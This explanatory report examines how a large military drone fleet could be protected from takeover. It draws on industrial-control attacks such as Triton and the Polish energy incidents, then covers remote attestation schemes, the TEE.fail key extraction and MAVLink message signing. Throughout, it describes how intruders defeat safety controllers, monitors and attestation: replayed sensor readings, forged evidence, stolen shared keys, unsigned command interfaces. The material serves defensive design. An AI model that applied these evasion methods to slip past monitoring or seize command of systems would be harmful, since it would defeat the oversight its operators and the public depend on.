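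On June 2, 2017, the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). Engineers missed this early warning because they concluded that the fault was mechanical, and the refinery restarted after a week. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the later response, told a conference that the controllers' maker, Schneider Electric, had investigated badly. Schneider replied in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, and that the loss of power had erased the memory that might have revealed an attack.

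On August 4 six safety controllers began an emergency shutdown. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. The shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. This time it led investigators to the malware. Idaho National Laboratory dates the break-in to May 2017 at the latest, while the head of the security company Dragos told Dark Reading that the intruders had been there since 2014.

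Petro Rabigh discovered the intrusion because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that the controllers detected, the FBI says. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the controllers' redundant processors had compared their program code and found a discrepancy. Without those bugs, the refinery might have kept running while the intruders controlled its last line of protection. The intruders later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

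Other cases support the conclusion that a safeguard can fail along with the system it protects if both are on the same network. In Ukraine, the intruders scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At two Polish sites, the attacker disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. A safeguard on a shared network can still work, however. At a large Polish heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers, the attacker obtained privileged accounts and used the company's own administration tools to distribute data-destroying malware. CERT Polska reports that security software on the same network detected and blocked the malware.

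A fleet's emergency recall order is a safeguard of this kind. If it goes through the same command centre as every other order, a thief who takes over the centre can send it himself or stop the commander from sending it.

### Monitoring from outside the system

A second, smaller Polish plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came under attack the same morning. Its steam turbine stopped at around seven o'clock. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the staff assumed one of them had made an error and reported the event only for information. National investigators suspected an attack because they knew what was happening elsewhere that day. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they were right, and the attacker had been in the plant's network since December 18 and was still there when the staff began repairs.

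The attacker had reached the plant from a wind farm. Both sites used a private mobile data network, managed by a grid operator, that let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, but found that the same configuration is common in Poland. It advises plants that have no influence over such a network to trust it no more than the internet. A fleet whose drones share a radio network has a similar problem, since an attacker who captures one drone may be able to reach the others through it.

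Little evidence survived at the plant. The attacker had wrecked the controller he used to get in, and the staff erased the logs on others when they restored them to factory settings. An ordinary repair had also destroyed the traces of an attack at Petro Rabigh in June 2017. The investigators reconstructed what happened largely from the mobile operator's logs, which the attacker had not erased, and from a router at the wind farm that happened to keep its log through a reset. This took more than three months, and CERT Polska did not disclose the second attack until August 8, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

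These cases are a strong reason to use monitoring that does not depend on the monitored system. This requires separate sensors, a separate link to carry their readings, and a receiving computer that neither the plant's administrators nor anyone who has stolen their passwords can alter. Each part protects against a different threat, and few plants have all three.

After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to enforce "monitoring only" access with data diodes, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, rather than with software settings that could be changed. The FBI recommends one-way links for data that leaves a safety system. A diode prevents an intruder from entering through the monitoring link, but it does not check whether the data is true. Stuxnet's recorded readings would have passed through a diode as easily as real ones. Exposing them would have required a pressure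 gauge that Stuxnet could not reach.

For the patrol fleet, the radar tracks and patrol-boat sightings that can expose spoofing could serve as that gauge. The boats would not have to check every drone to detect the theft of a large part of the fleet. If 100 of the 1,000 drones are off course and the boats check 20 picked at random, they have only about a 12 percent chance of missing all the stray ones. If a single drone is off course, though, 20 random checks will miss it 98 percent of the time.

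Independent evidence is also useful only if someone takes it seriously. In June 2017 and December 2025, machinery visibly stopped, and people blamed a mechanical fault or a contractor's error. Those explanations were reasonable, because most stoppages are not attacks. CERT Polska concluded that plants should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents, since an outsider who sees several at once may recognise a pattern that no single plant can.

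### Where a fleet differs from a plant

A well-designed fleet would probably be harder to break into than these plants were. Many of the plants' devices had default passwords, and some remote-access systems required only a password. Designers of a new military system can avoid those mistakes.

In other respects a fleet is worse off. The Ukrainian companies could operate their grid by hand, Viasat could ship new modems, and the Polish plant's staff could reload saved programs, but nobody can physically reach a drone flying over the sea. Shutting down a refinery usually makes it safe, whereas a drone that shuts down in flight falls.

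Losing contact with a patrol drone is also a weaker sign of an attack than losing contact with a home modem. Home modems are normally online, so Viasat's staff could see them leaving the network. A drone may go silent because it is out of radio range, so its silence would not alert anyone.

Differences between plants slowed the attackers down too. The three Ukrainian companies used three different control products, and the intruders had to learn each one. The Polish farms had communications controllers from two manufacturers, and the attacker disabled each make in a different way. In a fleet of 1,000 identical drones, a method that works on one is likely to work on the rest.

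Most of these attackers wanted to stop something or break it. None is known to have run a plant for their own benefit, as a thief might use a stolen drone. The evidence about quiet, lasting control comes mainly from Stuxnet and Triton, which were both discovered because a computer malfunctioned. More careful intruders may have gone undetected.

### The threat in late 2026

States remain the main suspects in the most serious attacks, although investigators sometimes disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the Polish attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. Plant owners can establish what they have lost without knowing who attacked them.

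AI has sped up some of the work of breaking in. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure organisations worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes tools that automate much of an intrusion, from finding weak points to stealing data. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at government agencies and infrastructure organisations (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

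The FBI lists activity involving login pages, web applications and cloud services. It does not list the takeover of a control system, so the warning is not evidence that AI tools can run a power grid or command a fleet. But the warning is relevant to the early stages of such an attack. The intruders in Ukraine and at Petro Rabigh began in office networks and used stolen credentials to reach the controls, and those in Ukraine spent months preparing. If automated tools shorten that stage, defenders will have less time to notice the intrusion.

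The FBI recommends that organisations have their systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and have people review the action afterwards. It also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only specific tasks. Under these rules, a false alarm might lock an office employee out for an hour, but in a fleet it could cut the lawful commander off from drones already in the air.

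## How can machines prove what software they are running?

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant computer cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. This addresses the case in which an intruder alters a drone's program but leaves its credentials alone. *Standards-based Remote Attestation for Internet-of-Things Swarms*, by Song, Vučinić and Watteyne at the French research institute Inria, describes a robot whose firmware, or built-in software, has been altered by an attacker. The robot can still log in to its swarm because it has a valid certificate and private key.

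Comparing the hash of a drone's program with the approved hash would reveal any change to it. But when the drone is over the sea, only its own computer can compute the hash, and an intruder who altered the program could also make the computer report the approved value. Attestation addresses this by computing and signing the hash in a part of the drone that the intruder's software can't change.

### Checking one drone

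*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual vocabulary for attestation and defines the roles that any attestation system has to fill. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The document is informational, so it gives designers a common model but no protocol that products must follow.

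| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who might fill it in the patrol fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The drone |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A server run by the fleet's security staff |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The dispatch system that gives drones their orders |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The maker of the drone's security chip |
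| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should give | The company that builds the drones |

Suppose the ground crew switches on drone 417. The drone first runs code from read-only memory, which no software can rewrite. Before this code starts the next program, called the bootloader, it computes a hash of the bootloader, known as a measurement, and stores it where the bootloader can't change it. The bootloader then measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system measures the flight program and the AI model file.

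An altered flight program can't hide its own measurement, because the operating system measures the program before it runs. An intruder could also alter the operating system to misreport the flight program, but then the bootloader's measurement of the operating system wouldn't match the expected value. The verifier has to rely on the endorser's word for the read-only code, because that code is part of the root of trust.

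Many devices store their measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. According to *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), software can change the chip's measurement registers only by resetting or "extending" them. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together, so software can't write a value of its choice.

A toy version shows why this is useful. Suppose the register starts at 0, and each update multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the bootloader, operating system and flight program have measurements of 12, 45 and 31, the register goes to 12, then 68, then 32. If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement becomes 46, the register ends at 42. With this toy rule, an intruder could get back to 32 by making the last measurement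 21. With a real hash function, finding such a value is computationally infeasible, so a single number can stand for the whole start-up sequence.

At five past six, the verifier sends drone 417 a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce. The drone's security chip signs a message containing the nonce and the measurements, using an attestation key that is separate from the keys for orders, and the drone sends the message back. The verifier then checks four things:

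- The signature is valid, so nobody changed the message on its way.
- The key belongs to a drone in this fleet.
- The nonce is the one the verifier has just sent, so the reply is not a recording of an earlier one.
- The measurements match the reference values.

Checking only that the key belongs to a genuine product of the right manufacturer would not be enough, because an identical drone sold to another customer could also run approved software and return a fresh, properly signed reply. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make.

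The verifier sends its signed result to the dispatch system, which decides how to respond. If drone 417 passed, it gets its route for the day. If it failed, the dispatch system might keep it on the ground, flag it for repair or limit its network access. Birkholz and colleagues make distrust the default, so a drone with no result is treated like one that failed.

They also describe malware that blocks restarts so that an attacker can hold a fleet of devices for ransom. To counter it, they propose a timer in protected hardware that restarts the device into a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. This would suit a drone in its hangar better than one in flight.

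### Complications in practice

A drone may contain several computers, such as a flight controller, a radio and a processor for the AI model. If only the flight controller attests, an intruder who made the cameras skip certain boats would go unnoticed. RFC 9334 allows a lead attester to collect evidence from the other parts and send it all to the verifier.

While a software update is spreading through the fleet, the verifier has to accept the measurements of both the old and new versions as reference values. If staff forget to remove the old reference value afterwards, a drone still running a version with a known flaw will continue to pass. The evidence also needs to be kept confidential, because anyone who reads it can learn which drones run the flawed version.

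The verifier does not have to be in contact at the time of the decision. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the drone keeps the verifier's signed result and shows it to others, as a traveller shows a passport. A patrol boat could then check a drone without its own list of reference values. However, the result describes the drone as it was when the verifier issued the result.

Attestation can also let a machine check the devices that command it. One of the RFC's examples is dangerous equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. Patrol drones that did this could reject orders from a command-centre computer whose software someone had altered. This check probably would not have stopped the intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015, because they gave their commands through the grid's own control software.

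Attestation does not require an expensive computer. Song and colleagues hashed 520 kilobytes, the largest firmware image for their centimetre-scale robot, in 780 milliseconds on one small chip and 728 on another. They expect a robot to do this only a handful of times in its life, for example when it joins the swarm. Hashing time grows in proportion to file size, so a one-gigabyte AI model would take about 25 minutes at the slower chip's speed, though a drone that can run such a model would have a much faster processor. The security chip is also cheap. Hsu and colleagues found a TPM priced at $0.20 to $0.80 when bought 4,000 at a time.

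### From one drone to 1,000

Hsu and colleagues measured 0.53 seconds for one attestation on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, with a TPM attached. Checking 1,000 such machines one after another would take almost nine minutes, not counting transmission. The verifier could challenge them all at once, since each machine computes its own attestation, but then all 1,000 replies would have to share the same radio link.

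The problem is worse if drones far from the command centre can reach it only through other drones. If 1,000 drones form a line along the coast, each in range only of its neighbours, the farthest drone's reply has to make 1,000 hops, and all the replies together make 500,500. If each drone instead merged its neighbour's report with its own and passed on a single message, the total would fall to 1,000 hops.

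Large fleets pose some problems that sending fewer messages doesn't solve. Sharifi and colleagues warn that keys and verifiers may be hard to manage across large numbers of small drones and that unreliable links make attestation less reliable. They list attestation among a fleet's own members as a direction for future research.

### SEDA: counting up a tree

The idea of merging reports has been in print for more than a decade. In *SEDA* (2015), Asokan, Brasser and colleagues presented what they believed was the first attestation scheme for large swarms of devices.

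In SEDA, the operator first gives each device its keys and a certificate stating the hash of its approved software. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange certificates and agree on a secret key that only they share. Each device therefore has the hash of the software its neighbours should be running.

To check the swarm, the verifier sends a random challenge to any one device. That device contacts its neighbours, they contact theirs, and each device treats the first one to contact it as its parent. This forms a tree of every reachable device. Reports then travel from the outer branches back to the first device. Each parent compares its children's measurements with the certificates it has stored, and adds up how many devices below it were checked and how many passed. The first device signs the final totals and sends them to the verifier with its own measurement.

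The verifier gets a yes or no from two counts, the number of devices that passed and the number that answered. For the patrol fleet, the answer is yes only if the first drone passes and reports that 999 of 999 others passed. If a drone at the end of a branch has altered software, the report will be 998 of 999. If that drone doesn't answer at all, the report will be 998 of 998. Both results mean no, and with the basic scheme the verifier can't tell which drone is responsible. Asokan and colleagues describe an extension that adds the names of the failed devices but makes the messages longer.

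Devices at the same level of the tree can work at the same time, so the total time depends mainly on the number of levels. If every drone has up to four children, a fleet of 1,000 needs five levels below the first drone, and a fleet of a million needs ten. Asokan and colleagues implemented SEDA on two research designs for low-end devices, neither available as a manufactured chip, and used the timings to simulate swarms of up to 1,000,000 devices. The simulated time grew logarithmically with the number of devices in a tree and linearly in a chain.

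They also suggested checking a random sample. They calculated that with more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9 percent gives an estimate within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. Sampling saves little work in a small fleet, because the standard formula requires checking about 906 of 1,000 devices for the same precision. In a swarm of 100,000, an error of one percentage point is 1,000 devices, and a commander may care about a single stolen one.

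SEDA assumes that the network stays connected and that the links between machines don't change during the check. This holds for a formation that moves as a block, but not for patrol drones that constantly go in and out of each other's range.

### PADS: sharing a table

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme for networks whose connections keep changing. The scheme doesn't organize devices into a tree or require them all to be reachable at once.

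At a time set by a protected clock, each device measures its own software and compares the result with a stored list of good values. It also keeps a table with two bits for every device in the network: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first, it marks every other device as unknown. Devices regularly broadcast their tables, and each one merges the tables it receives into its own by keeping the lower value for each entry. "Healthy" therefore replaces "unknown", and "compromised" replaces both. After enough broadcasts, most devices have nearly the same table, and the verifier can get it from any healthy device in range.

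The verifier thus learns the state of each device by name, including which ones have not been heard from. This is more useful to the commander of the patrol fleet than a count, because a silent drone may just be out of range, as drones often are, or it may be compromised and avoiding the others so that they can't report it. Ambrosin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to treat a device whose state is unknown as compromised.

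The table takes only 250 bytes for 1,000 drones, and a full message takes 278. Ambrosin and colleagues tested PADS only in simulation. With about 8,200 randomly moving devices, 95 percent of them had recorded the state of 95 percent of the others in less than 70 seconds on average. The simulated radios had a range of at most 75 metres, and 128 devices shared one square kilometre. Drones spread along a coast would need much longer-range radios, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly their tables would converge.

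Ambrosin and colleagues simulated a version in which all devices share one secret key. Anyone who extracted the key from a single captured drone could forge reports from all of them and, because the lower value always takes precedence, mark the whole healthy fleet as compromised. The researchers note that individual keys would limit the damage but need more computation.

### DIAT: checking the data that drones exchange

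Drones that fly close together rely on each other's data. If one reports a false position, another may hit it. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a drone send important data with a proof that its software produced the data correctly.

Besides checking the stored program, DIAT records the jumps that the program makes while it runs, and the receiving drone checks that they form a path the program is allowed to take. This is called control-flow attestation. Doing it for all the software on a drone would take too long, so DIAT covers only the modules that handled the data in question. On a Pixhawk, a common flight controller, 13 modules were running while the drone determined its satellite position, but only one was involved in producing that position. Attesting that module took 0.84 seconds, compared with almost 40 seconds for all 13. DIAT also stores how often each jump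 occurred rather than the full sequence, which cut the record of jumps from about 178 kilobytes to 2.8.

The receiver learns whether one piece of data came from software that behaved properly. The check does not assess the sender as a whole or produce a list of results for the fleet.

DIAT has a better claim than SEDA or PADS to have been tested on real drones. Abera and colleagues measured it on a flight controller and demonstrated it on several drones flying in formation, then simulated up to 10,000 devices. DIAT is still slow for machines that need to avoid each other. Checking the position report took another 0.85 seconds, and if the receiver waits for both steps, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will move about 34 metres in that time.

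DIAT also assumes that the sensors are honest, so a spoofed drone would attach a valid proof to its wrong position.

### ESAU: attestation through a server the owner doesn't fully trust

Many owners of connected devices have a cloud service manage them, and that service also acts as the verifier. Hsu and colleagues at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan designed ESAU to limit what such a service can do. Each device ties its reply to one random number from the service and another from the owner, so the owner can check whether the service has forged a result. The service also can't log in to a device without the owner's part of the key.

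Devices pass their replies up a tree, as in SEDA, and each attaches a tag that authenticates its message. Parents merge the tags bit by bit, with a 1 wherever two tags differ, so 0101 and 0011 become 0110. The combined tag is therefore no longer than a single one. The server has the keys, so it can compute the combined tag it expects and compare it with the one it receives. If they match, it marks each device "good" or "bad" according to its measurement. Otherwise, at least one message is false, but the server can't easily determine which.

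Hsu and colleagues built a prototype of ESAU with a Raspberry Pi 4 and a TPM, and used its timings to simulate checking 100,000 devices arranged in a tree. The simulated check took 3.2 seconds when each device had two children and 1.7 seconds when it had eight. ESAU was slower than SEDA in the same simulation because TPM operations are slow. The simulated times may be too low, because the paper also gives 5.3 seconds for a single path five levels deep, which is hard to reconcile with 3.2 seconds for the two-child tree, which needs 16 levels.

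ESAU was designed for a fixed network, such as a factory's. It assumes that the server may try to learn the owner's secrets but that no attacker has taken over the server.

| Scheme | What the verifier learns | How its designers tested it | Network it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA (2015) | Two counts, giving a yes or no; a list of failed devices as an option | Prototypes on research designs; simulation of up to 1,000,000 devices | Fixed shape during the check |
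| PADS (2018) | Healthy, compromised or unknown for each device | Simulation only, with about 8,200 moving devices | Constantly changing |
| DIAT (2019) | Whether one piece of data was produced properly | Flight controller, formation flight, and simulation of up to 10,000 devices | Machines that exchange data directly |
| ESAU (2026) | Good or bad for each device | Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM; simulation of 100,000 devices | Fixed |

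These are four of many such schemes. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 and finds that they differ so much in whom they trust and what attacks they consider that their security is hard to compare. Most give the verifier a list of devices. Some count a silent device as unhealthy, while others report silent and unhealthy devices separately, so the same fleet could fail under one scheme and get a mixed report under another.

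None of this shows that a large fleet has ever been checked this way in service. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on the future of drone computing, presents repeated attestation during flight, without a central authority, as part of its vision. It also explains that extra computing in the air needs care because even a power-saving feature that varies a processor's speed can disturb the timing that stable flight depends on.

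### Software that changes after the measurement

A fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. If drone 417 measured its software at six in the morning and the verifier challenges it at noon, the reply will contain a new signature on six-hour-old measurements. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring the values are still accurate. They also acknowledge that a machine's state can always change right after it produces evidence, so a verifier can only decide how old a result it will accept.

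A drone can measure its software again in flight. Hsu and colleagues suggest that devices check the TPM's registers for changes every two to five seconds. But the registers change only when another component sends the TPM a new measurement, so checking them more often is useful only if that component keeps measuring the software.

Some attacks don't change the stored program or its hash, so a new measurement won't detect them. For example, an intruder may send input that makes a running program execute its own instructions in an order its programmers never intended. Nearly all the schemes that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed measure only stored code, so they would report a drone in this state as healthy.

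Control-flow attestation can detect many of these attacks, but not those in which the program follows a permitted path with false values. For example, an intruder might change a number that the program uses to calculate its position. Abera and colleagues excluded such attacks because no general method of detecting them was known.

### Reference values that nobody can rebuild

A matching hash shows that a drone is running the file that someone approved, but not what that file does. This is especially a problem for an AI model, because people can't tell its aims by inspecting its file. For ordinary software, they can at least read the source code, the human-readable text from which a compiler builds the file. But the hash is computed from the finished file, so they also need to know that the file was built from the source they read.

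They can find out by building the software themselves and comparing hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Builds often aren't reproducible, in some cases because the compiler inserts the time of the build, so two builds of identical source made a minute apart have different hashes. Other causes include folder names, the order in which the computer lists files, and random numbers the compiler generates.

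*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined how common the problem is in software for trusted execution environments. These are sealed-off areas of a processor supposed to protect a program even from the computer's own administrator, and their users rely on attestation to know what is running inside. Of 115 deployments, 88 did not provide both the source code and a finished version to compare with. Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild the other 27. They compiled 25, but only ten gave the right measurement, three of them with private help from the developers. In total, 105 of the 115 deployments, or 91 percent, were not reproducible.

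The reasons were partly organisational. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said their projects did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility. Some did not control the whole build, because other teams or companies supplied parts of it.

The study covered server and cloud software, so 91 percent is not an estimate for drones. A military buyer could also require the source code and exact build tools in its contract, which ordinary cloud customers can't do. But the result shows that attestation can be widely used even when no one outside the developer can tell what the approved hash stands for. In the patrol fleet, the company that builds the drones also supplies the reference values. If it inserted a hidden function before computing them, all 1,000 drones would still pass attestation.

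Even then, attestation has some value because it reveals changes made after approval. Developers can also improve the reference values by using fixed versions of all their tools and removing timestamps. Wilde and colleagues also describe a proposal to run the build inside a trusted execution environment, which would sign a statement linking the source to the finished file. An inspector could check that statement without repeating the build, but would have to trust the hardware that signed it.

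### Machines in an attacker's hands

SEDA, PADS, DIAT and ESAU are designed to resist attackers who can change software but can't tamper with hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a machine in a locked building, but less so for a drone that may come down in hostile territory, as the RQ-170 did in Iran.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that physical access to a server can undermine its attestation. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from computers with recent Intel and AMD processors, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers' website, *TEE.fail*, explains that the features they defeated are meant to protect data on remote servers that the data's owners do not control.

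Losing an attestation key is more serious than losing the data on one server, because whoever has the key can sign false evidence that a machine is running approved software. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that an attacker can do this on the affected Intel systems, which keep the key in main memory. Sakurai adds that a real repair would require changes to the processors' memory encryption, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

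AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside what the product is designed to resist. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

A patrol drone would probably use a different kind of processor and keep its attestation key in a separate chip, so TEE.fail does not show that anyone could extract that key. However, the fleet's verifier might well run on an affected server. If it did, the commander would need to know who had physical access to that server.

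Most of the proposed remedies would help her with that. Months before TEE.fail became public, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues pointed out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) that attestation does not reveal who operates a machine. They proposed linking the evidence to the operator through an identifier unique to each processor. They also wanted manufacturers to design against physical attacks, but thought this less likely because it would require new hardware.

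TEE Anchor implements the first idea. An organisation registers each of its machines and signs a certificate containing the processor's identifier. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, and AMD offers one for cloud providers. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a TPM to link the protected program to the provider's hardware.

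These remedies establish that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, and they assume that the organisation keeps attackers away from it. A captured drone breaks that assumption, but its identifier and certificate are still genuine, so it would pass until the owner revoked the certificate. TEE Anchor lets the owner do this without waiting for the chip manufacturer, but she first has to know that the drone has been captured.

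Some collective schemes try to detect captures by noticing missing devices. In one called DARPA (unrelated to the US research agency), devices regularly exchange short messages. Tampering with hardware takes time, so if a device falls silent for too long, its neighbours report it to the verifier as suspect. This should work well in a factory, where devices have no reason to go out of contact. But patrol drones are out of contact for hours on ordinary flights, so a time limit short enough to detect a capture would also flag many drones that were only out of range.

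## How does a machine know that an order is genuine?

Attestation gives the commander evidence about her drones, but the drones also need evidence about her, because any transmitter in range can send them something that looks like an order. Suppose drone 417 is halfway along the coast when it receives a radio order to turn back. Before it obeys, it should check who signed the order, whether the order is fresh, and whether the signer may give it. The drone needs all three checks because a recording of yesterday's recall order still has the commander's genuine signature, and a technician can send a fresh, properly signed recall without the authority to order one.

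### What MAVLink signing checks

MAVLink is a compact message format that drones and ground stations use to communicate. The two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, both use it. The Dronecode Foundation, which hosts the project, said in July 2026 that MAVLink had been proven on more than a million vehicles, according to *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). The first version had no authentication, as *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains, so anyone who could transmit on a drone's frequency could send it commands. MAVLink 2 added optional message signing.

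When signing is on, the ground station and the drone hold the same 32-byte secret key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender joins the key, the message and a timestamp, computes their SHA-256 hash, and attaches the first 48 bits of the hash to the message. The drone repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key can only guess those 48 bits, with a one in 281 trillion chance of being right each time. At 1,000 guesses a second, a correct guess would take almost 9,000 years on average.

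MAVLink's method is a message authentication code, not a public-key signature, so every drone in the fleet that can check an order also contains the secret needed to forge one. A public-key signature would let a drone check orders without being able to produce them.

The timestamp keeps an attacker from replaying a recorded message. It counts time since the start of 2015 in units of 10 microseconds, and the drone rejects a message whose timestamp is older than the last one from the same source on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. Unlike the nonce in attestation, a timestamp doesn't require an exchange of messages, so the commander can give an order to a drone that can receive messages but can't reply.

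But the drone has to know the time. MAVLink's documentation tells designers of drones without a built-in clock to take the time from satellite signals, which an adversary may be spoofing. The drone should also save its latest timestamp regularly. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that PX4 saves it during a proper shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. So after a restart, the saved time is usually from when someone last loaded a key, which may have been months ago.

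MAVLink signing does not establish whether a signer has the right to give a particular order. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* describes the key as controlling whether the autopilot will respond to commands, so a technician given the key to adjust one setting can also send the drone somewhere else. DJI's servers had a similar flaw: they authenticated a customer correctly, then gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. A fleet that uses MAVLink needs another way to separate the technician's powers from the commander's.

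PX4's documentation lists three types of message that a drone accepts unsigned even when signing is on, because the equipment that sends them may be unable to sign: radio status reports, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. According to the release notes for PX4 version 1.18, a drone with signing on now accepts unsigned aircraft positions and collision warnings only over a link that its operator has set up for a traffic receiver.

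### How many fleets use it?

MAVLink message signing stays off until someone loads a key. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, warns that anyone with access to an unsigned MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command session on the drone's computer. NIST classifies the vulnerability as missing authentication.

Sardana (2026), an engineer at the Indian telecoms company Airtel, claims that "almost no real-world PX4 fleet" enables signing. The claim appears in the abstract of his talk for the PX4 developers' summit in Prague on October 9, 2026. He says fleets leave it off because nobody has production-ready tools to distribute, replace and revoke keys across dozens of drones in the air, so most swarms still accept any correctly formatted command from whatever radio reaches them.

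Sardana's claim is plausible, but nobody cited here has measured it. He gives no figures, and his talk was to present a remedy for the problem. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* supports him in general terms, describing MAVLink deployments as typically operating with "implicit trust".

The difficulty of handling keys may also be only part of the explanation, because PX4 went without signing for years. In *Message Signing In PX4*, an undated forum thread, a user named John noted that developers had merged none of the proposals to add it, including one open since 2021. Someone replied that encrypting the radio connection would be better. Some operators presumably do that, and their drones would not obey just any transmitter. But the encryption in one common family of drone radios has a familiar weakness, because every radio in a network uses the same fixed key.

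### The life of a key

A key has to be created, loaded, stored, replaced and eventually destroyed, and a fleet of 1,000 drones multiplies the work at nearly every stage.

The ground station usually creates the key, either with a random generator or by hashing a phrase that someone types. The hash of "coastguard1" looks like 32 random bytes, but anyone who guesses the phrase can compute the same key.

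Next, someone has to load the key onto each drone. MAVLink's documentation recommends using a secure connection such as a USB cable, to one device at a time, and says the loading message should never be broadcast. At five minutes a drone, loading 1,000 drones would take about 83 hours. PX4 1.18 also accepts keys by radio, so nobody has to go to each drone. But signing doesn't encrypt anything, so an eavesdropper could read a key sent over an unprotected radio link.

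PX4 stores the key in a file on the drone's SD card, where anyone holding the card can read it. The documentation therefore advises users to keep the drone physically secure, which they can't do once it has crashed in hostile territory.

Regular replacement, or rotation, limits how long a stolen key remains useful. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* states that PX4 has no automatic rotation, and that whoever builds PX4 into a product is responsible for securing the links. An operator replaces a key by sending a new one in a message signed with the current one. In version 1.18, the drone refuses any such change while it is "armed", meaning that its motors are enabled. This prevents a thief with the key from locking the operator out of a drone in flight. It also prevents the operator from replacing the stolen key until the drone has landed, when the thief can also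 sign a key change.

If the ground stations lose the key, no software can recover it, and someone has to remove the card or reinstall the software on each drone by hand. Owners who used signing in PX4 1.17 also have to load their keys again when they upgrade to version 1.18.

Destroying a key in time is hardest when an enemy has the machine. Many military encryption devices can erase their keys on command or when someone opens the case, a process called zeroisation. But an erase command has to reach the drone, and the RQ-170's operators had already lost contact with it. A drone could instead erase its key after a long time without contact, but if it had only been out of range, it could then no longer recognise its lawful commander.

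### One captured drone

Suppose drone 417 comes down across the border and its captors read the key from its card. What they can do with the key depends on how the owner distributed keys before the flight.

| Arrangement | What the captors can forge | What the owner has to replace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key shared by the whole fleet | Orders to the other 999 drones | The key on 999 drones and at the command centre | Little, until a drone is lost |
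| A different secret key for each drone | Orders to drone 417 and reports from it | Nothing on the other drones; the command centre stops trusting drone 417's key | A separate message to each drone for every fleet-wide order |
| The commander's public key on every drone | No orders; reports from drone 417 if it has a private key of its own | Nothing on the other drones; the command centre stops trusting drone 417's key | Longer signatures and more computation |

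*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* states that MAVLink signing requires all devices in a network to share a key. According to MAVLink's own documentation, however, the protocol allows a designer to store several keys or use a different one for each connection, although the standard software libraries support only one key per link. A fleet owner can therefore keep MAVLink without sharing one key across the whole fleet, provided someone writes the software to manage 1,000 keys.

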